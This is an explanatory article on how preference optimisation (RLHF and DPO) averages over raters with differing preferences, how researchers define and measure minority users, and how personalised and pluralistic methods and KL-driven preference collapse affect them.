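# Testing whether preference optimisation serves users with minority preferences

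## How preference optimisation averages over the people who rate

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to write more of what they prefer. It comes after the developer has trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers use comparisons because nobody can fully specify a good answer, while people are fairly good at recognising one. This works well when raters mostly agree. When they disagree, the usual methods still learn a single set of preferences for everybody, so a user with uncommon preferences may get poor answers while the overall score looks fine. Researchers test for this failure with simulated and real users, and understanding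 their tests requires some idea of how the training handles disagreement.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a rater chose. The standard way to use these comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF in three phases: fine-tuning on good answers, fitting a reward model to the comparisons, and optimising the language model against that reward model.

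The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect numbers with choices, most developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The formula allows for only one kind of disagreement, in which everyone has the same underlying tastes but sometimes picks the other answer by chance.

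In the last phase the developer trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers, to maximise

average reward of its answers − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is normally the fine-tuned model from the first phase. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. (Halpern and colleagues write the same price as 1/β, so a large β in their survey means a weak penalty.)

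Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a separate reward model. Under the objective above, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. The developer can therefore substitute the remaining expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy on the comparisons, with the KL limit entering through the reference model. A DPO policy thus has an implicit reward model, so the averaging described below also applies to it.

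### What one reward model learns from a divided group

The reward model's input contains the prompt and the answer but nothing about the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the rater's choice but is unavailable to the model.

Suppose the raters fall into groups. Group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons between A and B, and its members choose A with probability p(u). The chance that a comparison drawn at random from the pooled data favours A is then

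P = η(1) × p(1) + η(2) × p(2) + … 

with one term for each group. Let q be the probability that the reward model predicts for A. Its average loss on this pair is

−P log q − (1 − P) log(1 − q)

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires P/q = (1 − P)/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = P. So the best available prediction is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons. A small group whose members rate a lot can therefore outweigh a large group whose members rate little. More data brings the estimate closer to this average rather than to any one group's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation for any number of groups.

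In the simplest case, 80 per cent of raters always prefer A, 20 per cent always prefer B, and everyone rates equally often, so P = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The fitted model gives A a lead of 1.39 points and predicts that every user has a 0.8 probability of preferring A, although each user's actual probability is either 1 or 0. Using the higher-scoring answer as the prediction gives the right result for all of the majority's comparisons and the wrong one for all of the minority's, for an overall accuracy of 80 per cent. Training the policy can then make matters worse, because under a weak KL penalty even a modest lead for A can result in a policy that almost never produces B.

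A second population, in which every person wavers and picks A four times in five, would produce exactly the same model. Anonymous data cannot distinguish this population, which has no minority, from the first, in which a fifth of users are badly served. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent deployments reduce each pair to its majority vote before fitting. That step removes even the 80–20 split from the data.

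Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which this would matter. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The comparisons miss this difference in stakes because they record only which answer each rater picked.

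Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that would fit group u. The bound is proportional to ε × (1 − η(u)), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With two groups that differ from each other, the bound for a 20 per cent group is four times the bound for an 80 per cent group. The result requires ε to be positive, which is a real restriction when there are more than two groups. It also concerns the parameters of a fairly simple kind of reward model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any particular size.

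"Average" is only a loose description when there are more than two answers. The mixture result holds exactly for a single pair, but a reward model has to give each answer one score that accounts for every pair at once. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry groups cannot in general be written as one Bradley–Terry model, so these scores cannot in general match the mixture on every pair. Instead, they rank answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule under which an answer ranks higher the more likely a random rater is to prefer it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models that have unlimited data and can score each answer independently, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO.

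A Borda ranking can differ from a ranking by mean reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for first by mean reward, but medium comes first by Borda count, though no group strongly prefers it. Medium wins only about 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either rival, so the learned preference for it would be slight. A more substantial example uses a Pew Research Center question on how likely 5,101 Americans were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning. The third of the four options, which was each group's second or third choice, came first by Borda count, while "not at all likely" came first by mean reward. A modest change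 in which alternatives the comparisons included changed the Borda winner. This is a concern for anyone running experiments in this area, because the result depends on how the answers were sampled as well as on what people prefer.

### The methods under test

The simplest option is to keep one policy for everyone and choose more carefully what it maximises. Shirali and colleagues recommend the mean reward across types of user. Anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine this mean, but the researchers show that a little information about raters helps. If each comparison is paired with another from the same person, a developer can make a first-order correction to DPO. People also sometimes want a single policy, for instance when the system cannot tell who is asking, or when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

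Chakraborty and colleagues still train a single policy, but they fit a separate reward model for each group and use a max-min objective. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Policy training then finds the group with the lowest expected reward at each step and updates the policy in that group's favour. In their tests with simulated raters, this raised the smaller group's win rate. Shirali and colleagues object to the max-min principle because comparisons fix only the gaps between a group's scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores contradicts none of the comparisons, but it can change which group looks worst off. Anyone who uses max-min therefore needs a further assumption to put the groups' scores on a common scale.

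With a mixture of policies, one set of weights doesn't have to serve everyone. In the "rewarded soups" approach, developers tune separate copies of a model on different rewards and interpolate between the copies' weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) is about covering many preferences with a small portfolio of policies. In Modular Pluralism, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, a base model works with community-specific models, and another model merges their outputs into one answer.

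Reward models conditioned on the user add the missing input. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which an encoder reads a few of one person's comparisons and infers a probability distribution over a hidden user variable z. The reward model scores answers given z, so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. The policy can take z as an input too. The only extra data this method needs is several comparisons known to come from the same rater. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10 to 25 per cent over earlier RLHF approaches in predicting rewards for users whose preferences conflict. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several related methods, including low-rank and ideal-point models, which also compress a user's tastes into a few numbers.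 By contrast, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a spread of scores for each answer, which shows that people disagree but doesn't predict what any particular user would choose.

The last family, which overlaps with the one before, adapts to a new user from a few examples of that user's choices. PAL, a framework by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), learns structure that many users share and then places a new user within it. On a Reddit summarisation dataset, they report accuracy 1.7 per cent better than the previous best method for users in the training data and 36 per cent better for users outside it. Group Preference Optimization does something similar for groups, taking a few examples as context when the model answers. *SynthesizeMe!* (2025) builds a written prompt for the reward model from a user's earlier interactions. It notes that each user supplies only a few comparisons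 and that any one of them is an uncertain sign of what that user wants, and both difficulties affect the whole family.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, claims that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with minority preferences gain substantially and nobody else loses. Her main figure is a 15 to 30 per cent advantage for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. This is an overall gain that could have gone entirely to users with common tastes, so it cannot support the claim about minorities without a breakdown by user.

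### Pluralism and serving one person

Papers about these methods often give their goal as pluralistic alignment, but the phrase covers several aims, and a model can meet one without meeting the others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of political opinions the public finds acceptable). A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

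Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, apply all three aims to the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under the Overton aim, a good response covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping current access. Under the steerable aim, someone specifies that access for people with limited mobility comes first, and a good response follows that priority. Under the distributional aim, if residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three positions, the model's answers over many runs should split the same way. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation separately because it concerns whether a response suits a particular individual.

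The 80:20 example shows that a model can match the population's preferences without serving individual users well. A model that matches the population's frequencies perfectly gives A in 80 per cent of its answers and B in 20 per cent, whoever is asking. Majority users therefore get their preferred answer four times in five, and minority users one time in five. Overall, 68 per cent of answers match the preference of the person who receives them, against 80 per cent for a policy that always gives A. The model passes the distributional test perfectly but serves users worse on average than the majority policy, and it still fails minority users most of the time.

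Covering the range of preferences in one response works no better when users disagree about style, because a response can set out two political views but cannot be both short and long. Steering comes closer to serving an individual, provided that the user can and does state the relevant preference. A system that works from a group label instead may follow the label well but be wrong about the person, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that using broad attributes invites stereotyping.

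Conversely, a system that accurately predicts each user's choices and gives everyone exactly what they like may never show any of them a view they do not already hold. It would pass a test of personal service and fail the Overton test. The same training can also move two of the pluralistic measures in opposite directions. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment training and found that training mostly moved them further from human survey answers. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where zero means identical distributions. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from longer responses, which combine in one text what the model before alignment would have spread over several.

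Even with a single aim, a failure can go unnoticed if the reference population is too coarse. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question. In one group 80 per cent say yes, and in the other 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

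## What counts as a minority in a preference experiment

An experimenter who asks whether a method fails minority users must first decide who those users are. Researchers in this field use at least five definitions, often under the same name, and they cover different people.

A numerical minority is a group that supplies a small share of the users or of the training data. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning for one of its two datasets. It simulates 500 users who each prefer one of five styles of answer. Three of the styles have 5 per cent of users each, and the paper counts these groups as minorities. The other two styles have 25 and 60 per cent, so the 25 per cent group counts as part of the majority, although three users in four prefer some other style. A group's share of the users can also differ from its share of the data, because some groups provide more ratings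 than others.

The worst-off group is the one with the lowest measured score under a given method, whatever its size. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, call it the "reward minority" to distinguish it from a "statistical minority", which is a small group. They prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over possible answers. That condition doesn't depend on group size, so a large group can be the worst off.

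A group's size affects whether a developer can help it when it is the worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which most raters want positive film reviews and the rest want concise ones. As the group that wanted concise reviews shrank, max-min training gave it steadily worse scores, and it needed roughly a 20 per cent share to come near parity. A reward model trained on a small group's few comparisons estimates that group's preferences poorly.

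A dissenting user is someone whose choices systematically go against those of most other users. Zhao and colleagues define the minority this way in their other dataset, a version of PersonalLLM with 100 simulated users. For each of a user's preferences, they find the fraction of the other 99 users who would choose the same way, then average these fractions into a "support rate". The 15 users with the lowest rates form the minority. This cut-off always produces a minority, even in a population that agrees on nearly everything. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a theoretical paper on recommender systems, uses a looser criterion. It counts a user as part of the minority if the thing she likes most is niche, even if she shares all the majority's other tastes.

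A demographic subgroup is a group of people who share a recorded attribute, such as age, religion or country. Wu and Bodhwani accept such attributes for defining and auditing a reference population, but not as evidence that the group has one viewpoint, because members differ and a label can change meaning between surveys. Demographic questions also intrude on privacy. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that survey answers about people's online preferences were a very useful alternative for predicting how they would rate text.

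An inferred cluster is a set of users whom an algorithm has grouped by their choices or profiles. *P-GenRM* (2026) divides the users of PRISM, a dataset of real people's ratings, into persona groups of very unequal size. Its accuracy is 0.6521 when every group has equal weight and 0.6532 when every comparison has equal weight. It is therefore about as accurate for small clusters as for large ones on average. That result doesn't show how accurate it is for dissenting users, because the algorithm may have put some of them in large clusters.

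Any two of these meanings can come apart:

| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Numerical minority and worst-off group | A 10 per cent group with ordinary tastes scores as high as anyone, while a 60 per cent group with hard-to-predict tastes scores lowest. |
| Numerical minority and dissenting user | Users from one small country prefer the same answers as everyone else. |
| Numerical minority and demographic subgroup | Women are a demographic subgroup and about half of the users. |
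| Numerical minority and inferred cluster | A clustering algorithm puts 70 per cent of users into a single cluster. |
| Worst-off group and dissenting user | A personalised method learns a dissenter's tastes well but confuses two users with ordinary tastes. |
| Worst-off group and demographic subgroup | All age groups have the same average score, and the users with the lowest scores are scattered across them. |
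| Worst-off group and inferred cluster | An algorithm finds a cluster of users who like short answers, and that cluster has the highest scores of all. |
| Dissenting user and demographic subgroup | Of two neighbours with the same age, sex and religion, one likes what most users like and the other does not. |
| Dissenting user and inferred cluster | One user's tastes resemble nobody else's, so the algorithm assigns him to the nearest large cluster. |
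| Demographic subgroup and inferred cluster | The users who like short answers come from every age group and country. |

### Majority-vote accuracy

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, define minority users by how often they agree with the majority. A user's majority-vote accuracy is the share of comparisons on which that user chose the answer most users chose. Random choice corresponds to a score of 0.5, so they classify anyone below that as a minority user.

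The measure has some odd properties. When every user judges every pair, the average of the users' scores equals the average share of users on the winning side. That share is never less than half, so the scores can't average less than 0.5. But most of the individual scores can still fall below it. Take five users and three comparisons. Anna loses the vote on comparisons 1 and 2, Ben on 2 and 3, and Carla on 1 and 3, while the other two users never lose. Every comparison has a three-to-two majority, yet three of the five users score 0.33, and under the 0.5 rule most of the population is in the minority. (Voting theorists know this pattern as Anscombe's paradox.)

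A user's own vote also counts towards the majority, which matters when there are few users. If the other four people in a group of five split evenly, the fifth is in the majority whatever she picks. If this happens on 20 per cent of comparisons, someone who flips a coin every time will score 0.6 rather than 0.5.

Majority-vote accuracy also does not depend on the size of each majority. A user who sides with 51 out of 100 people on every comparison gets a perfect score of 1, but would score just over 0.5 on the average agreement that Zhao and colleagues measure.

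### The comparison of eight methods

Dong and colleagues' study (Findings of EMNLP, November 2025) uses three datasets. P-SOUPS contains synthetic users with opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. Reddit TL;DR contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers kept the five annotators who had rated the most. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models stand in for eight users.

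The researchers describe each dataset before testing on it. They report two measures of disagreement, the share of comparisons on which any user differs from the others and the share on which at least 30 per cent of users differ from the majority. They also consider consistency, which is how reliably a person would make the same choice again. The simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. The researchers leave consistency unknown for TL;DR because measuring it would require repeated questions, but they think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9.

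| | P-SOUPS | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| Any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| At least 30% of users dissent | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority-vote accuracy, lowest to highest user | 0.51–0.59 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.33–0.93 |
| Consistency | 1 | unknown | 1 |
| Accuracy of ordinary reward model | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
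| Accuracy of individual reward models | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy of shared personalised model | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The accuracies are averages over users with the largest training sets (50,000, 35,000 and 100,000 samples respectively). In PersonalLLM, disagreement is common but usually uneven. With eight users, 30 per cent means at least three people, so on 71 per cent of comparisons only one or two disagreed with the majority. User 8, whose majority-vote accuracy is 0.33, is the only user in the three datasets whom Dong and colleagues identify as a minority.

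Two of the eight methods are not personalised. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is an ordinary reward model fine-tuned on everyone's aggregated choices. The simplest personalised method uses a separate reward model for each person. A conditional model receives the user's ID as text before the prompt. The shared personalised model learns a vector for each user, and its training combines predictions for that user with predictions for a generic user. The other three are variational preference learning, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), and a retrieval method that puts a user's three most relevant past comparisons into a language model's prompt.

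The shared personalised model beat the ordinary one by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. The shared model needed enough data to pool. With 1,000 P-SOUPS samples it scored 0.55, against 0.74 for individual models, but it overtook them at 10,000. The conditional model and GPO stayed near 0.5 on P-SOUPS however much data they had, and retrieval stayed near 0.5 on every dataset.

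Dong and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by the "room for personalisation", which is the gap between the accuracy of a non-personalised reward model and the consistency of users' own choices. Consistency is the upper limit because a model cannot reliably predict choices that people would not repeat. The most that personalisation could add is therefore 0.51 on P-SOUPS and 0.26 on PersonalLLM.

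The researchers report a strong correlation between this room and the actual gains, but they have only three datasets, and for TL;DR the room is unknown. If its annotators had a consistency of 0.9, the room would be 0.26, the same as on PersonalLLM, yet the gain on TL;DR was much smaller. A single model that predicted the majority perfectly would score between 0.81 and 0.87 on the five TL;DR annotators, but the ordinary model scored 0.64. This may explain the small gain, because most of the shortfall came from failing to predict preferences that the annotators shared, which personalisation does not address.

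A newer measure estimates how much each user gains from personal reward weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits one set of weights to each person, then scores that person's held-out comparisons twice, once with their own weights and once with those of another user chosen at random. The difference is the gain from using the right person's weights. A second figure gives the gain over weights that everyone shares. If it is zero, the personal part of the model has learned nothing that carries over to new comparisons.

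### The user at 0.33

In PersonalLLM, the ordinary reward model predicted only 35 per cent of user 8's choices, compared with an average of 77 per cent for the other seven users. This is close to user 8's majority-vote accuracy of 33 per cent, as expected if the model had learned the majority's preferences and applied them to everybody. The existing reward model had scored 40 per cent on user 8 before fine-tuning, so training on the pooled data lowered accuracy for that user while raising it for most others.

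Individual reward models raised user 8's score to 0.71. This was a real recovery, but user 8 still scored lowest, and a perfectly consistent user could score much higher. The shared personalised model scored 0.57 for user 8 and averaged 0.88 for the other seven users, compared with 0.82 for individual models. Moving from individual models to the shared one therefore raised the others' average by 6 points and lowered user 8's score by 14, while the average over all eight rose. A researcher who looked only at the overall average would pick the method that serves user 8 less well.

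GPO did better still for user 8, at 0.81, but it scored only 0.46 on user 2 and 0.49 on user 7. The ordinary model had scored 0.82 on user 2. Under GPO, the dissenting user was therefore among the best served, and the two worst served were users whom the 0.5 rule does not flag. The scores for variational preference learning match the ordinary model's to two decimals for all eight users. Either the method made no use of the information it had about each user, or the table repeats a row by mistake.

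All of this concerns one simulated user, "user 8", which is a reward model rather than a person. It is the only dissenting user in the evidence for Dong and colleagues' claim that personalisation protects minority viewpoints, because no user in P-SOUPS or TL;DR scored below 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues provide a partial check with their 15 low-support users in PersonalLLM. An ordinary reward model predicted 56.7 per cent of those users' choices, against 87.9 per cent for the other 85. Variational preference learning did worse for the minority, at 50.3 per cent, and GPO did much worse, at 34.0 per cent. The shared personalised method reached 70.3 per cent. Their own method, PAFO, reached 75.0 per cent without lowering the majority's score. It trains separate reward models for the majority and the minority, then trains one model to imitate both.

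These results support Dong and colleagues' claims that an ordinary model serves dissenting users worse and that a shared personalised model closes only part of the gap. They contradict the good result for GPO. The studies differ in base model and in data per user (Zhao and colleagues gave each user 20 training comparisons), so the cause is unclear. The 15 users are also not really independent cases. Zhao and colleagues built each user as a weighted mixture of ten reward models, with a setting that puts nearly all the weight on one of them. The 100 users are thus close to copies of about ten, and the minority probably represents only two or three reward models, which may well include user 8's.

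### New users, and the "personalisation tax"

Dong and colleagues also tested the methods on new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each. On PersonalLLM, GPO scored 0.83 with 30 comparisons and 0.85 with 100, the latter matching individual models trained on the full dataset. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 0.73 to 0.75, about the same as the ordinary model's 0.74. Fine-tuning the ordinary model on the new user's few comparisons made it slightly worse, at 0.71 to 0.73. The researchers report one figure for each method and amount of data. Separate results for new users who disagree with the majority would be useful, because GPO failed on users 2 and 7.

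Finally, to test for side effects, they fine-tuned an existing reward model on each dataset and ran it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model recognises the better answer in chat, safety and reasoning problems. They report losses of up to 20 per cent on safety and reasoning, which they call the "personalisation tax". For individual models trained on P-SOUPS, however, the 20-point fall was in chat, from 0.96 to 0.76, while safety fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and reasoning from 0.84 to 0.77. Individual models trained on TL;DR showed no loss.

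The name is also questionable, because the ordinary reward model, which does no personalising, lost more on the same data: safety fell to 0.70 and reasoning to 0.58. It also lost more than the individual models in every category on PersonalLLM. The damage seems to come from any fine-tuning on these comparisons, and pooling users who contradict each other makes it worse. Minority users still have a practical reason for concern, since a reward model that fits someone's tastes may have become worse at recognising a safe or correct answer.

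### Hard cases for the 0.5 rule

A rater who pays no attention can look like a dissenter. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models such a person as someone who judges carefully on some comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. If c is the share judged carefully and a is the person's agreement with the majority on those, the expected score (leaving aside the effect of the person's own vote) is

c × a + (1 − c) × 0.5

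Carelessness pulls scores towards 0.5 from either side, so it cannot by itself push anyone's expected score below 0.5. Chance can push an observed score below 0.5 when there is little data. Someone who flips a coin for each of 20 comparisons will score below 0.5 about 41 per cent of the time. A score of 0.33 is therefore weak evidence of a minority preference after 20 comparisons but strong evidence after several thousand, and a rule that ignores the number of comparisons will mislabel people. Carelessness can also make a real dissenter harder to detect. With a = 0.33 and half the comparisons judged carefully, the formula gives a score of about 0.42.

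Someone who has misread the instructions and always marks the worse answer is harder to detect, because that person is consistent and scores far below 0.5. Asking annotators for their reasons helps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment team asked for written justifications on 28 per cent of annotations in the main phase and removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality checks. Asking the same question again helps with a different problem. Pluralistic methods are for genuine preferences, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates from "non-attitudes", where the annotator has no preference and answers only because the task demands it. Unstable answers to repeated questions are a sign of non-attitudes, and the paper recommends excluding or down-weighting such answers.

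Quality control can also make the opposite mistake and treat disagreement as error. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators labelling 500 items, with 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other. The two groups held opposite opinions on some items, and annotators sometimes answered at random. Five standard methods for extracting the correct label stayed accurate for the majority, but they got steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the share of divisive items rose. One of them, MACE, also estimates each annotator's competence. Its estimates correlated with true competence at 0.58, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' own model, which infers a separate correct label for each group. Ivey and colleagues warn that developers who use the standard approach may mistake good annotators for bad ones. However, their own model needs to know each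 annotator's group in advance, so it can't protect dissenters whose group wasn't recorded.

Users' scores in P-SOUPS run from 0.51 to 0.59, so the rule, which looks for users below 0.5, finds no minority. But the ordinary reward model does no better than chance on this dataset. The majority on a typical comparison is slim, and its members change from one comparison to the next. Averaging fails every user here, and a study that looked only for scores below 0.5 would miss this. P-SOUPS is a good test of whether a method can handle conflicting preferences, but a gain on it, even one of 37 points, is no evidence about how the method serves minorities.

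People can also be in the minority on only one topic. Suppose a vegetarian agrees with the majority on everything except recipes, which make up 5 per cent of the comparisons. Her majority-vote accuracy is 0.95, but the model gets every recipe wrong for her. The five TL;DR annotators, with scores of 0.81 to 0.87, are a mild example. Each disagreed with the majority on 13 to 19 per cent of comparisons, but the overall score does not show whether those disagreements were scattered or concentrated in one kind of post. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a more serious case, low-income college applicants, who may share most of the majority's tastes but differ on the one subject where they have most to lose. An experimenter can detect such cases by computing the score separately for each topic, though each score is then based on fewer comparisons.

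Intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, have the same shortage of respondents. Wu and Bodhwani point out that an estimate by age, gender and religion may use far fewer respondents than an estimate by age and gender. Suppose a survey has 1,500 respondents. Four age bands, two genders and six religions make 48 groups with an average of 31 people each. If half of such a group prefers answer A, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, and many groups will be smaller than average.

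Collecting more ratings at random is an inefficient way to recover a small group's opinions. In Ivey and colleagues' simulation, five ratings per item were enough to recover the opinions of a 30 per cent group with 92 per cent accuracy, but a 10 per cent group would have needed more than 15. With five annotators drawn at random, about one item in six has nobody from the 30 per cent group, and nearly three in five have nobody from the 10 per cent group. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group covers enough items instead of just increasing the total number of ratings.

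When only a few people rate each item, two groups may also seem to disagree purely by chance. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) proposes a statistic that uses all the comments in a dataset to separate real polarisation between groups from chance disagreement. It also gives a reason to keep small groups in the analysis, because sometimes only members of the group that a comment targets will recognise its coded language, and their lone dissent is then the accurate rating. Researchers often still have to leave such groups out. When Ivey and colleagues moved from simulation to real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, they dropped every group that had supplied 5 per cent or less of the annotations, so that the models would have enough examples of each remaining group.

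## What consensus collapse is and how it shows in measurements

"Consensus collapse" has no settled definition. Here it means that a system loses the differences between users during training and gives everyone what most users prefer. Researchers also use "collapse" for problems unrelated to disagreement between people. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, for example, uses it for reward models that end up with the same distribution of scores for every prompt.

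Averaging in the reward model, amplification during policy training, and a personalised model that ignores its user input can all contribute to consensus collapse. Loss of variety in wording can look like consensus collapse but may have a different cause. An experimenter can't tell which of these has happened from a low diversity score or a poor result for minority users, and the remedies differ.

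### Averaging in the reward model

If 60 per cent of users prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer answer B, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons loses information about which users prefer B but still represents what share of them do.

With more than two answers, averaging can also favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule, which pooled reward models approximately follow, rewards broad acceptability. It ranks answers lower when some people love them and others strongly oppose them, and critics say it therefore favours bland answers. Developers who reduce each pair to its majority vote instead get the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win.

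### Amplification by the KL-regularised objective

Policy training can turn a modest lead into near-certainty even if the reward model represents the split exactly. For two answers, the best policy under the standard objective satisfies

odds of A = reference odds of A × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In the 60–40 example, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, so its odds of A over B are 1. With β = 1, the trained policy's odds are exp(0.405) = 1.5, and it gives A 60 per cent of the time. With the same reward model and β = 0.1, the odds are exp(4.05), or about 58, and the policy gives A about 98 per cent of the time. Dividing the reward gap by 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power.

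The reference policy matters as well. These are the optimal policy's frequencies for answer A when 60 per cent of people prefer it:

| | Reference gives A 10% of the time | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |

With β = 1 and a reference policy that favours B, the trained policy mostly gives the minority's answer, so the distortion doesn't always favour the majority. With a weak enough penalty, however, the trained policy will give the majority's answer unless the reference policy almost never does.

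Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute it to the reference policy. With β = 1, the trained policy matches the reward model only if the reference policy is uniform over all valid answers, and no real language model is. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the trained policy does too, for any finite reward.

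*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The two accounts are compatible. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even when preferences split 51–49, as Xiao and colleagues also prove. The penalty prevents this, but it pulls the policy towards the reference model's proportions, which may not resemble the split in people's preferences.

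Xiao and colleagues looked for the effect in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each test prompt and comparing their probabilities. Under the reference model, one answer was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1. They suggest length as a possible explanation, because a text's probability is a product over all its tokens and tends to shrink rapidly as the text grows. The result is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of opinions, since a ten-word and a fifty-word recommendation of tea have very different probabilities but express the same preference. To learn whether the model still reflects tea drinkers' preferences, an experimenter has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that recommend tea.

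### The preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability of answer y. Averaged over the policy's answers, this bonus is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads. The policy then maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y)

At the maximum, this quantity must be the same for every answer, or moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the total. So log π(y) equals r(y) plus a constant, and π(y) is proportional to exp(r(y)). In the 60–40 example the policy gives A exactly 60 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only regulariser with the matching property, apart from extra terms that don't affect which policy is best.

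The plain version produced unreadable text because most possible token strings are meaningless, and the bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over them. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity (generally lower for more natural text) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. The researchers therefore apply the bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the usual KL penalty for the rest.

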